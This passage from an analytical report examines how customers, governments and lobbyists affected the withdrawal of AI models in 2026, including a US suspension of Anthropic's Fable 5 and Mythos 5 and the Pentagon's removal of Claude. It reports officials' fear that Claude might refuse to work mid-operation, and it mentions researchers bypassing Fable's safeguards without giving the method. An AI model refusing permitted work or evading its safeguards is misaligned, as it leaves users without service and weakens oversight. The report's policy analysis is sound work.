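Well-known disputes also give a distorted picture of customers' influence. If a bank that spends millions of dollars on a model asks its provider for three more months and gets them, neither side has any reason to announce it. If such agreements happen, large customers have more influence than the public record suggests. But a bank that publicly defended a model its provider had called dangerous would have to explain itself to its customers and regulators, a risk that the people who demanded GPT-4o back didn't face.

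## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic and its customers both wanted to keep the models running, which should have given the customers their best chance of influence. Both models went offline within hours. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks, but Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days. Security experts, members of Congress and one customer objected in the meantime, but Anthropic's negotiations with the government explain the models' return better than the objections do.

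### From launch to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets vetted organisations use Anthropic's models to find flaws in their own software. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to a Mythos model in early June.

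Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

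On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic says the government phoned at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and left them running.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 pm. Its other models stayed available. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the order would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

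The order's legal basis was doubtful. It treated API access to a model as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But the order also warned of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied in less than five hours. A provider facing such penalties may have to switch off its model before a court rules, even if it expects to win.

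The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, while allied governments were still waiting for access, with no date set, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

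### Companies that raised the alarm

Amazon had good commercial reasons to protect Fable, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models. Yet Jassy's call led to the order. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also contacted senior officials before the models went offline. A financial stake in a provider evidently does not guarantee that a company will defend the provider's models.

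Amazon may have had more to fear from the model than from its withdrawal. It runs computer systems for many businesses and governments, and a model that helped attackers could endanger all of them. However, Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether he foresaw the order, and he also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models.

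Amazon then stayed out of the negotiations for at least the first week, though it later helped Anthropic review the evidence. None of the detailed news accounts describes customers privately lobbying officials to bring the models back. That is weak evidence that nobody did, because both sides could easily have kept such conversations quiet.

### The open letter

Within two days, on Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the startup Corridor, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatories that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media counted 126 early that week, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 on 16 June.

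The letter's 126 signatories included 21 chief executives and at least 26 current or former heads of security. The count does not show how many of the chief executives' companies used Fable or Mythos. The letter listed affiliations for reference only, so Zoom's head of security did not sign on Zoom's behalf. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described the signatories as executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. A legislator who read that could easily have thought that the companies themselves had objected.

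Nearly 150 people signed the letter within four days of the order, which was still quick. Olson's point that scattered losers struggle to organise hardly applied, because signing a letter takes almost no effort and nobody had to pay for a campaign. Many of the signatories also worked in the same profession, which fits Colgan and colleagues' finding that people mobilise most easily when they already share an institution.

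Anthropic helped the critics by showing Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, who then publicly criticised the order and signed the letter. But the company's public response may have hardened the government's position. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials disliked its dismissal of Amazon's report and regarded an expert it had brought in as a "radical Democrat".

### Whether users needed these two models

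The signatories argued mainly that other models could already do what had alarmed the government, and Anthropic's tests supported this. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

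If those tests are right, the order did little to stop attackers from getting this kind of help, because they could use another model. Defenders could do the same, yet the signatories also complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Korman, the startup founder, objected that the letter's statements contradicted each other.

Both complaints could be true if Fable was no better than other models at the tasks in Amazon's report but better at different ones. But the public probably lost little in security work. Fable's safeguards already sent many cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, so a defender who asked Fable for help often got the older model's answer. The greater loss was probably in ordinary programming.

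Members of Project Glasswing may have lost more. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, whereas the signatories called models of its kind "quite good" but "not uniquely good". If Anthropic is right, no other model could fully replace Mythos 5 for the companies that used it.

But Anthropic's description also strengthens the government's case. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, so anyone who completely defeated its safeguards would have Mythos's abilities. Anthropic said nobody had done this. The government may have seen the small bypass as a sign that a larger one was possible. Tests of other models cannot settle that question because they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. An administration official told Axios that rival models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos's level.

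### What customers did

Companies that resell access to many models handled the suspension much like an outage. One of them, Vercel, told customers it did not know if or when Fable would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. Another, LLM Gateway, recommended Opus 4.8 and said customers could swap it in "without changing the rest of your request". A customer that had moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable that week could go back to a model it had already tested.

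Traffic on OpenRouter suggests that many customers did stay with Anthropic. *Quantitative Analysis*, a post on a personal website, gives weekly totals for the text that customers sent to models through the gateway, along with each provider's share. Multiplying the two gives Anthropic's traffic:

| Week in June 2026 | All models, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
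| 2–8, before the launch | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15, launch and suspension | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points after the suspension, mostly because traffic grew elsewhere. Its own traffic fell by only about 5% from the launch week and remained more than a fifth higher than before the launch. The post concludes that competitors took Anthropic's customers, but if many had abandoned the company along with Fable, its traffic would probably have dropped much further.

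Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that cost about a tenth as much as Fable. According to the post, GLM models rose from nothing to 6.7% of traffic in two weeks. However, its daily figures show that before the suspension an older GLM model was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total. The post evidently left that model out of its weekly shares, which exaggerates how suddenly customers turned to Z.ai.

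The weekly figures have other limits. Fable was available for just over three days of the launch week, so that week's figures combine use of the new model with the first days of its suspension. The figures do not track individual customers, so new customers could have hidden the departure of old ones. They also cover only OpenRouter's customers, who probably switch models more readily than most.

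Legion LegalTech, a startup and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Its complaint called Fable "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* noted that the model had been available for little more than three days. Unless Legion's platform was equally new, it must have run on something else before Fable. A company seeking an urgent court order must also show serious harm, which gives it good reason to describe its dependence in the strongest terms.

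Legion's suit shows that a single firm can act without waiting for others to share the cost. The suit was still pending when the government lifted the controls.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), says that businesses, public agencies and researchers "have come to rely on these technologies". "These technologies" refers to advanced AI in general, and the letter names no business harmed by the loss of Fable or Mythos.

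The members asked Lutnick twelve questions about the order, including the legal authority for it, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June, but did not ask him to restore the models. The letter mentions discussions with "relevant experts" but gives no sign that customers had asked the members to write. Still, it shows that legislators will cite businesses' reliance on AI within a week of a withdrawal, even when the models are almost new.

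### Why the models came back

The protests and the negotiations overlapped, so either could appear to have caused the models' return:

| Date | Government and Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The government issues the order, and Anthropic switches off both models | |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington by this date | Experts publish the open letter |
| 16 June | Talks reach an impasse | The letter has nearly 150 signatories |
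| 18 June | Politico reports work on a deal | Four House members write to Lutnick |
| 23 June | | Legion sues |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 | The House members' deadline for answers |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | |

A US official quoted by Axios gave the fullest account of the negotiations. The official said Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, but the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, told it that its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then made more changes, which the heads of various agencies gradually approved. People familiar with the talks likewise told Wingrove and Metz that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with their security concerns.

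The order of events supports this account, although an official has an obvious reason to credit the government's own experts rather than outside pressure. The open letter had gathered most of its known signatories by 16 June, when the talks were at an impasse, and the government kept the controls in place for another two weeks. By the time it lifted them, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government first relaxed the controls on the day of the House members' deadline, but none of the accounts connects the two.

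Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond fixing the bypass, although some extended work it was already doing with the government. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models so that officials can test them before release, and to warn officials quickly about serious bypasses. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work with other companies on a voluntary safety standard.

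Anthropic had strong reasons to settle with the government, regardless of any protest. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the government, or the risk that officials might switch off its models again, could have obstructed the share sale.

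Outside pressure may still have affected the terms. In the first week, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. They eventually accepted a filter that blocks one technique almost every time. The experts' letter may have helped persuade them, but Anthropic had been making the same technical point since the day of the order. Foreign governments' objections and the order's weak legal basis may also have contributed.

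The settlement brought Fable back with stricter safeguards, which inconvenienced customers. The new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to Opus 4.8. The signatories had noted that security experts already joked about how strict Fable's earlier safeguards were. Subscribers could also use Fable for only half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they had to pay extra. The government probably did not cause that change, since Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* had reported earlier that Anthropic planned to include the new models in subscriptions for only two weeks.

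### The limits of a three-day-old model

Experts took only two days to produce an open letter, but both models were offline in less than five hours, so the signatories were trying to reverse a withdrawal that had already happened. If a model is dangerous, this order matters a great deal, because the model is already off during any delay that protesters cause. A longer public warning would give them a chance to act while it was still running.

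The case provides little evidence about firms that depend deeply on a model, because nobody had spent months fine-tuning Fable, building agents around it or taking it through customers' security reviews. The research firm Forrester judged that the direct loss was limited for this reason, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. Firms that had used a model for two years might have resisted much harder, or they might have been too busy moving their products to other models to organise any resistance.

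Glasswing's members are a partial exception, because some had been using an earlier Mythos model since April. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again before it allowed Fable's return. That could mean officials took these organisations' dependence seriously, but Anthropic had also started with vetted partners when it first introduced Mythos, because they were less likely to misuse it.

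Fable's users also had an unusually good fallback in Opus 4.8. The government was worried about people getting around Fable's safeguards, so it did not object to customers using Opus 4.8 instead. If Fable had been misaligned, Opus 4.8 might have come under suspicion too.

Finally, the signatories did not believe that Fable was dangerous when they defended it. Some people in the industry might have supported the suspension if the evidence of danger had been stronger. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos should not necessarily be restricted yet, but that a time might come when models could do serious harm to American companies.

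## Governments and militaries as dependent customers

A government may have to order the withdrawal of a model that its own soldiers and analysts use every day, which would make it both the decision-maker and a customer harmed by the decision. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was in roughly this position in June 2026. Iran Herald's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, a republished RT story that relays the New York Times, reports that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos 5 to look for software weaknesses when the government's own export-control order took the model offline. The NSA was still one of the two bodies that then rejected Anthropic's first repairs, so if the story is right, losing the tool did not make the agency lenient.

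Mythos 5 was only days old at the time. The Pentagon had used Claude for more than a year before deciding to remove it, so the Pentagon's experience is better evidence of how a deeply dependent government behaves.

### A dispute over two limits

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Pentagon staff used Claude through Palantir, a defence software company. Until early 2026, no other frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) was publicly known to run on those networks.

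Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The same month, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Officials say an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Axios reports in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon.

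Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took the question as a threat. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) relays his account of warning Hegseth that the software might refuse to work during the next raid, when the Pentagon had no other provider. By this account, officials' fear of losing the model helped start the dispute that led to its removal. Another official conceded to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

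On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and it refused. O'Brien and Toropin's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that President Trump then told most agencies to stop using the company's products at once but gave the Pentagon six months. On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to foreign adversaries' products. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

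The most dependent user, which was using Claude in a war, therefore got the longest deadline. According to Capital Brief, Palantir's Maven system, which analyses intelligence and helps to rank targets, relied on Claude during the US campaign in Iran. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei offered to help with the handover so that troops would not lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

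The Pentagon kept using Claude in combat for months after declaring it a security risk. That was defensible if the risk was that Claude might refuse an order. If officials had instead suspected that Claude was misaligned, targeting would have been among the most dangerous uses to continue, yet they would have had the same military reasons for wanting to keep it for another six months.

### Staff who took their time

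Installing a different model was the easier part of replacing Claude. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Maven contained prompts and workflows developers had built with Claude Code, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

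Some staff did not want to switch because they considered Claude better than the alternatives, and developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. According to the Reuters report, some were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still creating automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Some of them went back to querying datasets in Excel.

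This kind of resistance avoids Olson's problem that people who lose from a decision are often scattered and struggle to organise. Each employee can work slowly without a campaign, a budget or anyone else's help, and outsiders will have trouble noticing. But it works only while the model is still running, so nobody could have resisted this way if Anthropic had switched Claude off.

These employees did not believe they were protecting a dangerous model, since the dispute was about contract terms. Evidence of danger might have made them act faster, but it would have had to reach people with security clearances who used Claude daily and had seen nothing wrong with it.

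### How long the removal took

On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Eight days later Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said Maven had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources contradicted him on when it stopped using Claude.

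The department said in October that its use of Claude had ended, more than a month late. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

If those statements are accurate, the whole move took about seven months, well under Saunders's estimate for certification alone. Electronics companies were similarly too pessimistic about replacing CFC solvents. The Pentagon also controls its own approvals, so it could speed them up, unlike a software firm waiting for a hospital's security review. But Michael did not explain what he was counting when he said 90%, and a system can be in use before every check on it is complete.

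Both men also had reasons to describe the move as painless. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar said that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. But the staff who went back to Excel were clearly worse off, at least for a while.

Accounts of the replacements' quality conflict too. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Months earlier, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since the models changed between the two statements. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes of work there matched four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to those systems, which did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their email.

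The Pentagon's dependence delayed Claude's removal but did not prevent it. The length of the delay seems to have depended mainly on who had to act. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the government's order to restrict them, whereas the government's own staff took seven months to stop using Claude after being told to. A government that needs a dangerous model gone quickly would therefore do better to have the provider switch it off than to ask each agency to stop using it.

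### Rivals ready to replace Claude

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting of Anthropic. It accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted after a public backlash. The Pentagon also brought in xAI and negotiated with Google. Smaller companies also benefited. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes defence startups suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors.

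This fits the view that a provider's rivals will welcome its removal. In March, Michael said he wanted all the providers on the same terms because he needed "redundancy". In September, he called relying on one model a mistake, regardless of what had happened with Anthropic. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and application developers choose among them.

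The new arrangement should make it easier for the Pentagon to lose any one provider, but open-weight models can be harder to withdraw. Nvidia, for example, cannot switch off a copy of Nemotron that runs on the Pentagon's own computers. If someone found a dangerous fault in it, only the Pentagon could remove the model, and the staff who use it would have to do so.

### Letters, briefs and two courts

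Trade associations objected to the blacklisting within days. On 4 March CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, joined BSA, SIIA and TechNet in a letter to the White House. They warned that labelling an American company a supply-chain risk would "inevitably lead to unintended consequences" for US leadership in AI. In June CCIA and other groups filed a brief asking a judge to rule for Anthropic. They argued that the government had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a threat to every company that sells to it, according to MLex's *Tech trade groups back Anthropic in fight against ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

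The associations were mainly defending predictable rules for government contractors, which many firms want whether or not they use Claude. An association can therefore get its members to support a provider even while some of them compete for the contracts that provider has lost. That support would be harder to get if the provider's model had proved dangerous, unless the government had also ignored its own procedures.

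The courts split over the government's actions against Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, and one supply-chain label. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

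Hegseth had also applied a label under a second law. Only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that label, which it upheld by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

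That reasoning could affect model withdrawals. The case concerned limits on how the Pentagon used Claude, but a provider that reserves the right to switch off an unsafe model would worry military planners for much the same reason. If the Pentagon treated that right as a supply-chain risk, providers might give it up to win contracts. Anthropic says being labeled a supply-chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in business. CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

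Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. According to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026), they argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that had fallen out of favour. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

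None of this kept Claude in use at the Pentagon. Lin ruled six days before the removal deadline, after staff had already moved most of the work. Division within the administration did not bring Claude back either. In early September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

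### Forcing a provider to keep supplying

A dependent government can also try to stop a provider from leaving. At the meeting on 24 February, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude even if Anthropic did not agree, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The threat failed, and when Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then turned to the supply-chain label.

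The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out that officials were calling Claude both a risk to the military and essential to it, which is hard to reconcile. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers', which officials do regularly. It also lets the president direct how a company allocates its services and make it accept a contract. Officials have seldom used those broader powers since the Korean War, so courts have hardly tested them.

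A lot depends on whether the government is demanding a product the company already sells. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein discusses the first three demands below, and the last two are extensions of his reasoning to a provider that wants to withdraw its own model.

| Demand on the provider | Existing product? | Government's legal position |
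|---|---|---|
| Serve the military before other customers | Yes | Well established |
| Supply the model without limits on its use | Disputed | Uncertain, perhaps slightly favourable |
| Retrain the model to remove its safeguards | Probably not | Weaker, with free-speech objections |
| Keep running a model the provider is about to withdraw | Yes | Probably fairly strong |
| Bring back a model the provider has already withdrawn | Disputed | Uncertain |

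If Anthropic concluded that Claude was misaligned and gave the Pentagon a week's notice that it would shut the model down, the government could order the company to keep performing its contract. Anthropic could hardly object that Claude was a new product while it was still supplying the model. That argument would be stronger if it had already withdrawn Claude from everyone. A provider that feared such an order would therefore have a reason to shut its model down before telling customers, so a power meant to protect access could make withdrawals more abrupt.

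Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest, keeping the model running while it asks a court for a temporary block, which can sometimes come within days. In June Anthropic complied with a legally doubtful demand to switch off two models because refusing was too risky, and the same pressure could make a provider keep a model running. Anthropic may not even be able to switch Claude off on classified networks, because Palantir hosts it there.

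Congress had extended the Act only until September 2026, so any later order would depend on a renewal. A government that wanted to keep a model could also use contracts, threats or other laws. Its reasons would sometimes be good, since abruptly losing a model in combat could kill people. But the officials weighing that danger against the risk of misalignment would themselves depend on the model for their operations.

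### Governments that depend on another country's models

Foreign governments had no say in the June suspension and got no phase-out. The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The model had been public for only three days, so few hospitals can have relied on it. Officials seemed more worried about what Washington might switch off next. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut off its users.

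Most of their proposals would take years. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Other politicians hoped to rely on Mistral, the leading European developer, whose models trail the best American ones. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubted that a race was worthwhile if the gap was only a few percentage points, and preferred smaller models that need less computing power.

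The European Commission had published its own plan on 3 June, nine days before the suspension. It includes a proposed law that aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The whole package, which also covers semiconductors and open-source software, would need an estimated €422 billion in investment over a decade, and the Commission had not settled where the money would come from. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

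The steps European governments had actually taken were more modest and came before June. The European Parliament had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft's products. Replacing a search engine is much easier than replacing a frontier model. A government that wanted protection sooner could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would probably have to accept weaker performance.

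Until governments have such alternatives, they cannot force the return of an American model. The Commission can ask Anthropic to withdraw a model from the EU, but it cannot make Washington allow one back. After the June suspension, allies could only ask for access to be restored and wait.

Building models at home would protect these governments from a foreign cut-off, but it would also give more of them a reason to defend a model that proved dangerous. If French ministries ran on a Mistral model that turned out to be misaligned, France would have to weigh its public services and a national champion against everyone else's safety. Withdrawing a whole class of models would also be harder. The US government could now remove many of the most capable models by ordering a few American companies to withdraw them, but if a dozen countries had built their own, each would have to agree to switch its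 models off.

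## Who lobbies in the name of startups and developers

Most downstream businesses are too small to employ lobbyists, so politicians usually hear about their needs from someone else. In the American campaigns against AI safety laws, investors have made most of the arguments. Many founders signed the investors' letters and a few founders supported the laws, but the main demands served companies that train models more than companies that buy access to them.

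The words "startup" and "developer" make it hard to tell whether a campaign represents the buyers of AI models or their makers. A startup may be a ten-person company that sends requests to Claude, or one that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to train a rival to Claude. Programmers call anyone who builds software a developer, but lawmakers use the word for the company that trains the model. To tell whom a coalition represents, it helps to ask who pays for it, who belongs to it, and whether its demands would help buyers or makers.

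### A bill about the largest models

The best-documented campaign concerned SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut a model down promptly. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

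A firm that fine-tuned a covered model took on these duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the computing power. Wiener's office said on a California State Senate page that the bill created "no new obligations for startups or business customers of AI products". That was accurate for a typical downstream business, though its provider might have raised prices. If a provider spent $30 million a year on compliance and charged it all to 300,000 business customers in proportion to their spending, the average customer would pay an extra $100 a year, and one that supplied 1% of the provider's revenue would pay an extra $300,000.

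### The founders' letter

In June 2024 the startup incubator Y Combinator published a letter against the bill. The Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reports that more than 140 AI startup founders signed it. Y Combinator called the letter "grassroots" and said it had collected the names in under 48 hours. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that the signatories included healthcare and finance companies, which are more likely to use a foundation model than to train one.

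Many downstream businesses therefore probably did speak for themselves, in that their founders agreed to sign. But Y Combinator, which owns shares in the startups it supports, wrote the letter. The signatories were also a small part of the industry. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the trade association for venture capital investors, counts over 4,200 California AI startups that had raised money since 2020. If all the signatories were among them, about 3% signed. Others may have agreed but missed the deadline, so the figure is weak evidence of how many founders opposed the bill.

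Wiener (2024) answered the letter's main objections one by one in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, that the size threshold was arbitrary, that courts might apply the bill to ordinary software, and that the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source AI. The first two objections concern companies that train very large models. Wiener replied to the first that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He also said that he had first asked for Y Combinator's views in 2023 and was still waiting for its detailed suggestions.

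The objection about open-source AI matters more to buyers. If Meta had stopped releasing its largest models for fear of the bill, startups that ran those models on their own computers would have had to find another supplier. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Y Combinator also feared the bill would "undermine competition". Startups that buy models benefit from competition among providers, so investors, open-weight developers and many downstream businesses wanted the same thing on this point.

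### Andreessen Horowitz's campaign

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned hardest against the bill. Fortune (2024) quotes its warning of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. *Lies and deception*, the journalist Lovely's critical account of the campaign, reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to oppose the bill.

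Andreessen Horowitz had mixed interests. The firm told Wiener in a 14-page letter (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024) that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and that funds it managed held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. Some of these train models and others buy access to them. The firm's example of a startup threatened by the bill had raised well over $100 million to train models.

The firm makes the argument that a downstream business would make in only one sentence of the letter. It wrote that startups and other businesses that rely on a covered model "may suddenly lose access" if California's attorney general ordered the developer to shut it down. The rest of the letter concerns criminal and civil liability, vague wording, California's economy, the constitution, and the treatment of open-source models. If the fear of losing a model had driven the campaign, it would probably have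 taken up more of the letter.

The sentence also overstated the attorney general's power. Under the June version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the attorney general had to sue for a shutdown, and a court could order one only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The firm was also wrong to write that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law, because small modifications left the duties with the original developer.

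Such errors can affect a law even after someone has corrected them. Opponents often said that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety, although the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* concludes that this misreading probably helped get the standard removed. The final text required "reasonable care" instead.

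Brice (2024) reports in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* that after the veto, Casado, a partner at the firm, said he was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead in the debate. His complaint is good evidence that investors had been speaking for the industry, because he is one of the most prominent of them.

### How the shutdown clause changed

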